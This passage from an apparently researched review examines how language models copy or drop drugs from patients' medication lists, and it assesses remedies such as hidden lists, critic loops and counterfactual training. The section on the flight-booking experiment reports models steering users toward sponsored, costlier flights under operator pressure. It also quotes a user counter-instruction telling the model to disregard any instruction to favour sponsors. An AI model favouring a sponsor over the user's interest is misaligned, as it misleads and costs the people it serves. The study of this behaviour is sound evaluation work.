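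This weakens the most impressive result, the sensitivity of 100%. The clinician found no problems in the patients the model had cleared, yet the model flagged such patients in 37% of later runs. Those flags may have been false alarms, or the clinician may have missed real problems because the model's first answer did not mention them. A drug that should have been stopped is easy to miss in this way. A second clinician who had not seen the answers could have helped determine which explanation was right, but the rules on access to the records made it hard to add one.

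The advice for the same patient also varied widely between repeated runs, with an average gap of 0.55 between the best and worst scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The clinician's scores averaged 0.83 for patients on up to four drugs and 0.65 for those on 15 or more, who have the most to gain from a review. Longer reasoning slightly lowered the automated score, from 0.459 to 0.435, because the model raised more false alarms.

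### Stopping drugs in the emergency department

In an earlier test, researchers asked GPT-4o directly whether patients should stop each of their drugs. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025) sampled 100 people aged 65 or over who had come to an American emergency department in early 2022. Each took at least five drugs, and together they took 712 oral drugs. The researchers used some of the patients to refine the prompts, then evaluated GPT-4o on 626 drugs taken by 92 others.

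GPT-4o first compared each drug with 81 published criteria for deprescribing and picked out the criteria that might apply. It then used the patient's test results, medical history and most recent notes to decide whether the patient met them. Two medical students did the same task, and emergency physicians settled disagreements between the students and the model.

In the first step, 83% of the criteria that GPT-4o picked out were relevant. In the second, only 47% of its recommendations to stop a drug were right, but it was right 93% of the time when it advised against stopping.

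The 93% is the share of drugs GPT-4o left alone that patients were right to keep taking. It doesn't measure how many of the drugs that should be stopped GPT-4o found. Suppose GPT-4o recommended stopping 100 of the 626 drugs. Then 47 of those recommendations would be right. Of the other 526 drugs, patients should also have stopped about 37 (7%). GPT-4o would therefore have found 47 of the 84 drugs that patients should have stopped, or 56%. The real share could be even lower, because the physicians did not review drugs that both the students and the model had left alone.

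Over half of GPT-4o's errors involved criteria with complicated conditions and exceptions, and another 39% involved missing or unclear information. In one case it advised stopping warfarin, a blood thinner, because a test showed the patient's blood was slow to clot. But the result was in the intended range for someone on warfarin. In another it advised stopping an antidepressant that can disturb the heart's rhythm, although the patient had no history of rhythm problems and no heart tracing to check. GPT-4o's own confidence ratings were little help in identifying such mistakes.

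### Do models always preserve the list?

These results show that models do not always preserve the medication list. Both models recommended stopping drugs that patients needed. The plain models in the PACE-RAG study also dropped about half of the hospital drugs that doctors kept.

The best evidence that models repeat listed drugs without evaluating them comes from intensive-care cases that Chase and colleagues gave to four models in 2023. The models tended to carry over drugs from the "current medications" section of the case. They recommended baclofen, a muscle relaxant, for a patient without the muscle stiffness it treats. They also recommended norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, at exactly the rate written in the record, although doctors would adjust the rate to reach a target pressure. To Chase and colleagues, the models seemed to be "simply transcribing data rather than evaluating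 the medications on their merits", but they did not count how often this happened.

The answers were often dangerous. In the 49 reviews of each model (seven pharmacists, seven cases), the pharmacists also noted any life-threatening recommendation:

| Model | Reviews that found a life-threatening recommendation | Cases in which at least one pharmacist found one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.3% | 3 of 7 |
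| Llama-2-70b | 28.6% | 6 of 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.8% | 7 of 7 |
| Claude-2 | 57.1% | 7 of 7 |

The percentages are shares of reviews, so one dangerous answer could count up to seven times. They also include mistakes unrelated to copying. For example, one model recommended 250 mL of a very concentrated salt solution, when the usual dose for that emergency is 30 mL.

When researchers asked GPT-3.5 about deprescribing, using vignettes about older people on many drugs, it readily recommended stopping some. The review *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models* reports that the model's advice followed guidelines for patients without cardiovascular disease but was less accurate in other cases.

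The results may differ because the models were asked different questions. Chase and colleagues showed the models a finished drug list and asked for a new one in the same format, which encourages a model to start from the old names. In a medication review, the task is to find what is wrong, so a model can name a listed drug in order to reject it. If so, a model that does well in a review might still include the drug in a prescription. These studies cannot confirm this explanation, because they also used different patients and models. Giving one model the same records with both questions would test it directly.

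### How a listed drug could harm a patient

A listed drug could lead to harm in at least six ways. None of these studies traced a patient's injury to a model's copying, so the table separates researchers' observations from inferences.

| Route | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The list is outdated or wrong | A model misread which drugs patients were taking | A patient goes back on a drug that a doctor stopped |
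| The reason for a drug has gone | Models kept drugs with no clear current purpose | They kept them because of the list |
| A treatment has already failed | A model advised restarting drugs that a patient had stopped | It would do the same with drugs that had failed |
| A better drug goes unmentioned | A model omitted drugs that patients needed | Old drugs drew attention away from them |
| A familiar name reassures the reviewer | Flawed AI suggestions lowered doctors' performance | The effect is stronger for a drug the doctor already knows |
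| The advice enters the record | AI tools put wrong drug names in records | Later models copy the mistakes |

In several NHS cases, the medication list misled the model. A 95-year-old man's record listed two ACE inhibitors, ramipril and quinapril. A note explained that ramipril was a substitute until quinapril came back into stock, but the model still warned that he was taking both. Another patient's record listed simvastatin as active, although her doctor had told her to pause it during a course of antibiotics. The model advised her to stop it immediately. In both cases the model treated the list as accurate, but this led it to advise stopping a drug unnecessarily rather than to recommend the drugs already listed.

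Missing entries can be more dangerous. A woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her medication list, probably because a hospital supplied it. The model advised starting insulin urgently. If a doctor had prescribed it without asking whether she already had any, she could have taken insulin from both supplies and developed dangerously low blood glucose.

The NHS study cannot show how often lists contain such errors, because the clinician saw the same records as the model and could not check what patients were actually taking. It does show that the codes in a record reveal little about whether a drug is still right. Within three months, 30.8% of a patient's drugs changed when the code for a doctor's review indicated a problem, compared with 30.2% when it indicated no problem.

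A drug that is no longer needed often causes harm slowly. An unnecessary statin in the last months of life mainly means more pills and perhaps side effects. Stopping baclofen can be more dangerous than continuing it, because someone who has taken it for a long time can have seizures if they stop suddenly.

There is least evidence about treatments that have already failed. The clinician thought it reasonable to stop the frail 80-year-old's drugs because the patient was near the end of life; the drugs had not failed. In Turk's tests, models often took account of a statement that a treatment had failed, so the risk is probably greatest when a record shows that a drug treatment ended but not why.

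Omissions are hard to spot because a reader naturally checks the drugs that the answer names. For 28 of the NHS patients, everything the model flagged was correct, but it missed something else. In several cases it missed that a patient on methotrexate, a drug for arthritis, was not taking folic acid, which reduces methotrexate's side effects. The study does not show that the drugs already on the list caused these omissions.

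### When advice becomes part of the record

AI scribes, which turn consultations into notes, already write to the records that later models will read. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, had found scribes recording drug names and diagnoses incorrectly. The NHS was using 27 of these products, and none was regulated as a medical device.

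US Medicare updated its guidance on annual wellness visits in November 2026. According to Seugling, AI may now compare patients' medication lists and resolve differences between them for these visits, as long as a clinician reviews the result.

A model that copies drugs from the record would make old errors last longer. As an invented example, suppose an incorrect entry has a 50% chance of remaining after each review. If the reviews are independent, the chance that it is still there after four is 0.5⁴, or 6%. If copying raises the chance per review to 80%, the figure is 0.8⁴, or 41%. In practice, the reviews may not be independent, because every renewal gives the entry a more recent date, which may make the next reader less likely to question it.

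### Can a doctor catch the mistake?

A doctor's review protects patients best when the doctor and the model make different mistakes. Suppose each overlooks an outdated drug in 20% of cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will overlook it in 4% of cases. But if the doctor overlooks it in 60% of the cases where the model has recommended continuing it, both will overlook it in 12%.

A paper published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in late 2026 argues that this kind of overlap is a real danger. As Seugling summarizes it, clinicians' reasoning errors and those of chatbots add up instead of cancelling out. Doctors can also influence models. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports both helpful and harmful effects, so a doctor's mistaken view can shape the advice that the doctor then checks.

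Even doctors trained in AI can be misled by its mistakes, according to a randomised trial reported in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial gave six fictitious cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and let them consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a growing body of research in which physicians miss errors in AI-generated medical information.

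The trial was about diagnosis, so it did not test whether a familiar drug makes matters worse, but there are reasons to expect that it would. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs, and automation complacency, the tendency to watch a usually reliable system less closely. A doctor who renewed a drug last month may see the model's advice to continue it as a second opinion, even if the model took the drug from the doctor's own prescription.

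Doctors do not follow AI advice automatically. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a cluster-randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 of a system's most urgent alerts and judged 4.2% of the outputs at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these encounters and partly in another 57.3%. The trial found no evidence that the system changed how often they used antibiotics correctly or prescribed antimalarials incorrectly. However, doctors may accept advice to continue a listed drug more easily than they accept an alert, because they don't have to change anything to follow it.

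A model can also help a reviewer find mistakes. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes a test with 90 errors and other drug problems in 40 written cases. Pharmacists who worked with a model identified the problems 32% more accurately than pharmacists working alone, and also did better than the model alone. Combining a reviewer with a model therefore does not always compound their errors, but together they still missed a third of the problems that could have caused serious harm.

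### The cost of stopping too much

Advice to stop a drug needlessly is at least as well documented as advice to continue one needlessly. At least a dozen of the NHS study's 45 published vignettes involve advice to stop a drug without good reason, too abruptly or before arranging a replacement, while only three are listed as missed chances to stop one. The researchers chose the vignettes to illustrate kinds of failure, so these counts do not show how common each kind was, and the prompt's requirement for firm action probably increased the number of wrong stops.

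Some of this advice had the right aim but would have left the patient untreated. One patient with type 2 diabetes had an eGFR of 30 and poorly controlled glucose. The model advised stopping metformin, which is reasonable at that level of kidney function, but did not suggest another drug. The clinician warned that stopping it without a replacement would worsen the patient's glucose and speed up kidney decline. In another case, the model told a patient with a joint disease to pause methotrexate without first consulting the specialist who managed the disease. The pause could have brought the disease back.

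If doctors had followed all of GPT-4o's recommendations to stop a drug, 53 of every 100 stops would have been wrong. Following them would have done more good than harm only if each correct stop prevented more than 53/47, or about 1.13, times as much harm as each wrong one caused. That might be true of ibuprofen in a patient with heart failure, who can take paracetamol instead. It is less likely for a drug such as nebivolol, when stopping it could raise the patient's heart rate within days.

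Doctors also notice more easily when a necessary drug has been stopped than when a harmful one has been continued. A patient who stops a necessary drug may get worse soon afterwards, and the recent change is an obvious possible cause. When a harmful drug continues, the prescription has not changed, so the doctor may blame a new symptom on age or disease. For example, swollen ankles in a man with heart failure look like a symptom of the heart failure even when pioglitazone is making them worse.

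## What reduces copying, and what does it cost?

Several remedies could plausibly reduce copying, but no published study appears to have measured whether any of them does so for drugs on a medication list. The indirect evidence comes from experiments that tried to weaken other influences on a model, such as a patient's way of speaking or a sponsor's instructions, and from ablation studies that scored prescribing systems on agreement with doctors. Hiding the list while the model chooses a treatment has the clearest rationale. But every remedy could also make a model drop drugs that patients need.

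### Warnings in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, but short warnings have mostly had little effect. In their August 2026 study of patient voices, Choudhury and Saha tested three small Qwen2.5 models with a "bias-aware" prompt that told the models to focus on the clinical evidence and ignore writing style and background unless they were medically relevant. In the table, a case is unstable if the model got some of its three versions right and others wrong.

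| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, bias-aware | Unstable cases, plain prompt | Unstable cases, bias-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 38.44% | 39.89% | 36.67% | 43.00% |
| 3B | 48.78% | 48.56% | 42.33% | 39.67% |
| 7B | 56.33% | 56.22% | 32.00% | 31.67% |

The warning did not significantly improve accuracy. The smallest model had more unstable cases with the warning, although with 300 cases some of that increase could be chance. The questions came from medical exams, so the results don't measure copying from a drug list.

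*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* tested a warning about an earlier judgement, which is closer to the problem of an old prescription. Qwen3-8B estimated a patient's risk of needing a ventilator from a prompt that included an earlier estimate. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90%, with the patient's data unchanged, raised the model's estimate by 26 percentage points. Telling the model to assess the current evidence before considering the earlier estimate reduced the average shift towards that estimate by 1.41 points but made the answers no more accurate. Warning it that the earlier estimate might be wrong or outdated reduced the shift by 1.31 points but increased the average error by 0.39 points.

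Adding "this medication list may be out of date" to the prompt has the same weakness as the second instruction. The warning doesn't identify the outdated entries, so the model may discount metformin as readily as pioglitazone.

More specific signals of doubt may work better. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave models 61 published diagnostic cases along with a clinician's opinion, which was sometimes misleading. When prompts marked the clinician as uncertain, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the accuracy they had lost to misleading opinions and kept the benefit of good ones. A hospital could try something similar by marking the drugs that nobody has recently confirmed with the patient.

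Another option is to have the model state the influence. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that asking models to restate an irrelevant number before answering lowered anchoring on all five test questions, while longer reasoning did not. The effect was modest and not statistically significant, and anchoring rose in one model, DeepSeek-V3. Restating a patient's drug list would also repeat every name on it, which could strengthen contextual entrainment.

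### Asking for a comparison table

The largest effect of any prompt comes from an experiment on flight recommendations. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) told models that they worked for a booking site with sponsorship deals with three airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one for $500 to $700 on a similar schedule. The researchers added one of four short requests to the user's message, ran each version 100 times per model, and counted how often the models recommended the sponsored flight.

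| Request added by the user | Ten open models | GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The open models included Qwen3.5-9B from February 2026 and gpt-oss-120b from 2025. The table may account for little of the fall from 46.9% to 1.0%, because the same request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and a similar rule without a table reduced the figure to 2.4%. Maier and colleagues did not test a table without the rule.

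No single number, such as a price, can settle which drug to prescribe. A doctor could still ask the model for a table of all reasonable treatments, whether or not they are in the record, with columns for the condition each one treats, the reasons to avoid it and the relevant test results. For the 68-year-old man with heart failure, the table would list pioglitazone next to an SGLT2 inhibitor and include a space for pioglitazone's effect on the heart. But the model would have to fill in that space from its own knowledge, whereas the flight prices were in the prompt. If it wrote only "lowers glucose" in the pioglitazone row, it would make the same mistake despite the table.

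The sponsorship deal was also a commercial pressure that the model could safely disregard. A medication list contains facts that the model needs.

### Hiding the list, then restoring it

A two-step procedure could keep those facts without letting them influence the first choice of treatment. In the first step, software removes the man's medication list and every other mention of his three drugs. The model then uses his diagnoses, symptoms and test results to propose a treatment for each condition, and the software saves this plan.

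In the second step, the model receives the complete record and the saved plan. It must give each listed drug a verdict of continue, stop or change, with a reason based on the patient's current condition. A good answer would look like this:

| Listed drug | Plan made without the list | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | Modified-release metformin | Change | It suits his diabetes and kidney function, but NICE recommends the modified-release form |
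| Pioglitazone | SGLT2 inhibitor | Stop | It can worsen heart failure, and the SGLT2 inhibitor treats both conditions |
| Ibuprofen | Paracetamol | Stop | It causes fluid retention and can weaken his heart drugs |

The plan would also include an ACE inhibitor, a beta-blocker and an MRA. The model would check the new drugs against the restored list before adding any of them.

Without the medication list, the model has no drug name to repeat, no old prescription to renew and no prescriber to defer to, so the first step removes all three suspected causes of copying. If the model still chooses metformin, its choice is independent support for continuing the drug.

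The second step restores the drug list, so the model could still write "continue pioglitazone, glucose well controlled". The saved plan is meant to prevent this. In Ashrafi and Daneshjou's test of cancer drugs, models tended to follow a conclusion presented to them as their own, whether or not it was right. The plan could therefore help, but any mistake in it could carry over into the verdicts.

A drug's absence from the plan is therefore not enough reason to stop it. The woman in LAMO's sample prompt took venlafaxine, but her record did not say why. A plan made without her medication list would probably omit it, and stopping it abruptly could cause withdrawal symptoms. When the record gives no reason for a drug, it is usually safest to continue it until a clinician has asked the patient, unless it poses an urgent danger.

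Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on medication lists. The closest evidence is the ventilator experiment, which compared models' estimates made with and without their own earlier assessments. Including the earlier assessment made Qwen3-8B's new estimate worse in 46% of cases and better in 30%, and raised its average error by 3.62 points. The error also rose in seven other models, though by less. This favours hiding earlier judgements, but Qwen3-8B was barely better than chance at the task. The earlier assessment also contained no new facts about the patient, so hiding it lost no patient information.

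*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) similarly argues for hiding the earlier answer, in this case a grade. It tested warnings and step-by-step analysis on GPT-4.1 while the model graded a text with an earlier grade in view. It describes removing that grade as the direct way to avoid exposure, but did not test whether doing so reduces the bias.

Separate software should do the hiding, because asking the model to clean up the record may not work. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) studied clinical notes with stigmatising language about patients. Having a model reason step by step reduced the bias but did not remove it, and telling it to rewrite the note neutrally before deciding worked less well.

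### Letting in only the relevant history

ARMED, the system Chung and colleagues described in October 2026, hides only the parts of a patient's history that seem irrelevant. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, classifies each earlier hospital visit as relevant or irrelevant based on the current diagnoses and that visit's diagnoses and drugs. Drugs from relevant visits go into the final prompt under their own heading, and Qwen3-8B then selects the drug classes to recommend.

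The prompt also contains evidence from other patients. ARMED first searches for patients who match the full list of diagnoses. If the matches are too few or too weak, it splits the list into narrower searches, and it rewrites any search that still finds too little. This evidence gives the model a source of treatment ideas besides the patient's own history, although the model could copy from the other patients too.

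To test the search alone, Chung and colleagues ran ARMED on 1,000 admissions without any of the patients' own history. Extra searches helped when ARMED used them only as needed:

| Search for similar patients | F1 |
|---|---|
| One search | 0.4178 |
| Always several searches | 0.3943 |
| More searches only when needed | 0.4417 |

The relevance filter barely changed ARMED's overall score because it let almost every visit through. For the five patients it affected, average F1 rose from 0.3632 to 0.3908, and no patient's score fell. This is encouraging, but the researchers did not measure copying, and five patients are far too few to show that the filter reduces it.

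The filter also works on whole visits, whereas copying involves individual drugs. Suppose the man with heart failure had an earlier hospital visit for his diabetes, where doctors prescribed metformin and pioglitazone. The visit is relevant because he still has diabetes, so the filter would let both drugs through. To separate them, it would have to check whether the reason for each drug still holds and whether anything now rules that drug out.

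Chung and colleagues scored ARMED on how closely it matched recorded prescriptions and did not check its recommendations for drug interactions or against guidelines. On average, it recommended 14.7 drug classes per admission, 7.5 of which the doctors had not prescribed.

### A critic with a drug database

A system can also critique the model's output instead of filtering its prompt. *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), published in November, describes SEMPA, a system that uses the same LLM in two roles. A proposer drafts a prescription, and a critic scores it and lists objections. The score covers whether the draft treats every condition, is safe, uses drugs whose mechanisms fit the diseases, and is based on coherent reasoning. The proposer then revises the draft, for up to five rounds in all.

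Both roles receive short evidence cards about candidate drugs, drawn from the DrugBank database. After the last round, fixed rules remove drugs that interact too strongly or are contraindicated. SEMPA also improves its written instructions by comparing its successes and failures on earlier patients, without retraining the model.

The researchers tested SEMPA with the model GLM-5 on 100 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, removing one part of SEMPA at a time. The last column shows the share of recommended drug pairs with a known interaction.

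| Version | Jaccard | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.3116 | 1.72% |
| No search for candidate drugs | 0.2613 | 1.26% |
| No critic | 0.1866 | 0.00% |
| No learning from earlier patients | 0.2959 | 1.87% |
| No final rules | 0.2954 | 1.81% |

The critic mattered most. Without it, drug interactions disappeared, but only because the proposer gave a short, cautious list that left some of the patients' conditions untreated. The effects of the last two parts are small compared with the variation in the results. Asking a model to check its own work is no substitute for a well-designed review. In a separate comparison, a version of GLM-5 that criticised and revised its own answers in a single role had a Jaccard score of 0.0115, against 0.1469 for a plain prompt.

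One case suggests how a critic might catch copying. A 71-year-old man was in hospital with worsening heart failure, diabetes, atrial fibrillation and an eGFR of 38. He took metformin, warfarin and atorvastatin at home, and the proposer's first draft of 22 drugs included all three. The critic objected to metformin because his kidney function was reduced and his condition was unstable, and the proposer replaced it with insulin. The critic later recommended apixaban instead of warfarin because a blood test suggested the warfarin was not working well. The final list had nine drugs. When Jiang and colleagues removed the DrugBank cards, the critic no longer raised either objection, so it seems to have relied on the cards rather than on what GLM-5 had learned in training.

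It is unclear whether the first draft copied the home drugs, because metformin and warfarin both treat conditions the man has, and the database search had also supplied both as candidates. The draft also contained ketorolac, an NSAID he did not take at home and should not have received. Running the case without his home list would show whether the list made a difference.

In the same transcript, the critic wrongly approved the final list as covering the four core types of heart failure drug. It counted furosemide, a diuretic, as one of them, and the list lacked the SGLT2 inhibitor that NICE recommends. In the last round, the proposer also dropped omeprazole as unnecessary, although the man had acid reflux.

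Repeated sampling is a simpler check. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only recommendations that appeared in more than half of runs. Across 21 model configurations, this cut the average rate of repeating a clinician's potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%, and the rate for mildly harmful ones from 58.4% to 21.8%.

A majority rule removes occasional copying mistakes but can make frequent ones more common. If a model recommends a harmful listed drug in 40% of single runs, the drug has about a 13% chance of appearing in more than half of 20 runs. If the model recommends it in 60% of single runs, that chance rises to about 76%.

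### Training on invented patients

Remedies that change the model itself are the least tested ways to reduce copying. Nobody appears to have tested how switching off attention heads would affect prescriptions. Training on new data is easier, and a method from July 2026 suggests how it might work.

*Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* addresses a different problem, which is that models rarely recommend drugs that seldom appear in their training data. For each drug, the researchers gave GPT-4o the records of three real patients who had never received it. GPT-4o picked the patient for whom the drug was most plausible, then altered that patient's diagnoses, procedures and other drugs until the prescription made sense.

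To guide these changes, the researchers supplied items that often accompany the drug. They ranked each item *c* for a drug *m* by its relative risk:

relative risk = P(*c* | *m* prescribed) / P(*c* | *m* not prescribed)

If a diagnosis appeared in 30% of admissions with the drug and 3% of those without it, its relative risk would be 10. The researchers generated 30 invented cases per drug and added them to the real records used to train Llama-3.1-8B. They also trained the model to summarise a patient's record in relation to a particular drug. The table shows MIMIC-III F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

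| Training | Rarest quarter of drugs | Most common quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Real records only | 15.42 | 72.58 |
| With invented records | 18.23 | 72.80 |
| With summary training | 19.09 | 72.83 |
| With both | 20.61 | 73.48 |

The invented records alone raised the score for rare drugs by 2.81 points without lowering it for common ones. They may also make the model less likely to renew old prescriptions, because each record links a drug the patient had never taken to diagnoses that justify it. But the researchers did not score listed and new drugs separately, so the gain is not evidence that the model copied less. A licensed expert correctly told invented records from real ones 45% of the time, no better than the LLM judges.

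Training a model not to copy the medication list would require pairs of records with the same list but different correct answers. One record might describe a man with diabetes who should stay on pioglitazone, and the other the same man after a diagnosis of heart failure, when he should stop taking it. The correct answers would have to come from clinicians' judgment rather than past prescriptions. The data would also need plenty of patients who should keep their drugs, or the model could learn to recommend stopping listed drugs by default.

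### What a remedy can cost

Hiding the list also hides reasons not to prescribe a drug. If the man with heart failure took lithium for bipolar disorder, a plan made without his list might include ramipril, which can raise lithium to toxic levels. If he already took lisinopril for high blood pressure, the plan might give him two ACE inhibitors. And if ramipril had given him a bad cough last year, the plan might suggest it again. The two-step procedure protects him only if the second step catches all of these problems. Ordinary software can check the combined list for interactions and duplicates, but it might miss the cough if only an old letter mentions it.

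Context can be valuable. In Lopez and colleagues' study, expert opinions raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, while misleading opinions lowered it by 5.4. By those figures, hiding the opinion would improve accuracy only if it were misleading more than 20.4 / (20.4 + 5.4), or 79%, of the time. The comparison overstates the value of context, because the expert opinions contained the correct diagnosis and a model could gain by repeating it. It also counts every diagnosis equally, although one harmful drug recommendation may matter more than several good ones. Still, the results are a reason not to remove the medication list permanently.

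Pressure against repetition can also cause needless switching. Suppose patients take 1,000 listed drugs, of which 900 are right and 100 should stop, and a remedy changes the model's decisions as follows:

| Decision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful drugs wrongly kept | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Suitable drugs wrongly stopped or replaced | 18 of 900 | 54 of 900 |
| All wrong decisions | 78 | 84 |

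The remedy halves the number of harmful drugs kept but increases the total number of mistakes. The error rate for suitable drugs rose by only four percentage points, but suitable drugs outnumber harmful ones nine to one. The remedy may still be worth using if the harmful drugs are as dangerous as pioglitazone in heart failure and the needless changes are mostly between equivalent drugs. It would be a bad choice if the needless changes included stopping levodopa or a beta-blocker.

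SEMPA shows a mild form of this problem. Jiang and colleagues examined 23 stays with a Jaccard score below 0.20. In eight of them, the critic had flagged a risk of kidney or liver damage, and the proposer had dropped a whole class of drugs when a lower dose might have been enough. The critic did not penalise the omission because its safety score was already at the maximum. Still, SEMPA recommended more of the drugs that guidelines call for than RETAIN, a 2016 network, and fewer that older people should avoid, so avoiding risky drugs did not always lead to omitting needed ones.

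Extra checks also take time and money. SEMPA took an average of 38.7 seconds and cost about $0.06 per patient, compared with 0.4 seconds for SafeDrug, an older network. That delay is acceptable for a ward round but less so for a doctor with ten minutes per patient.

### What a hospital should measure

A hospital should test the system on the same records with and without the remedy before anyone acts on its advice. Clinicians who have not seen the answers should decide which drugs each patient needs, because Normand and colleagues found that seeing the answers influenced their grader. The scoring should also follow individual decisions over time, as Chen and colleagues do in RxEval, to capture changes during a hospital stay.

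| What to count | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Harmful listed drugs kept | Whether the remedy fixes the main problem |
| The copying effect for harmful and suitable drugs | Whether fewer mistakes depend on the list |
| Suitable listed drugs stopped or replaced | Needless switching |
| Needed drugs not started | Omissions that a focus on the list can hide |
| Interactions, duplicates and failed drugs prescribed again | The cost of hiding the list |

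The sample of suitable drugs has to be large because errors in that group are rare. Among 100 suitable drugs, a rise from two wrongly stopped to six could easily be chance, even though the same rise in the error rate across a whole hospital would affect many patients.

The hospital should also measure what clinicians prescribe after seeing the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts shifted their assessments towards an AI system's suggestion whether it was better or worse than their own first judgement, and they appeared to shift more under time pressure. A trial without time pressure could therefore make a method for reducing copying look safer than it would be in a busy clinic. Clinicians should test the method at their normal pace and record their own decision on each drug before the advice appears.

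After adoption, the hospital should keep counting the same errors and follow up patients whose doctors stopped a drug on the model's advice, since some will have restarted it or become ill. It should also repeat the original test whenever the supplier changes the model or the prompt.
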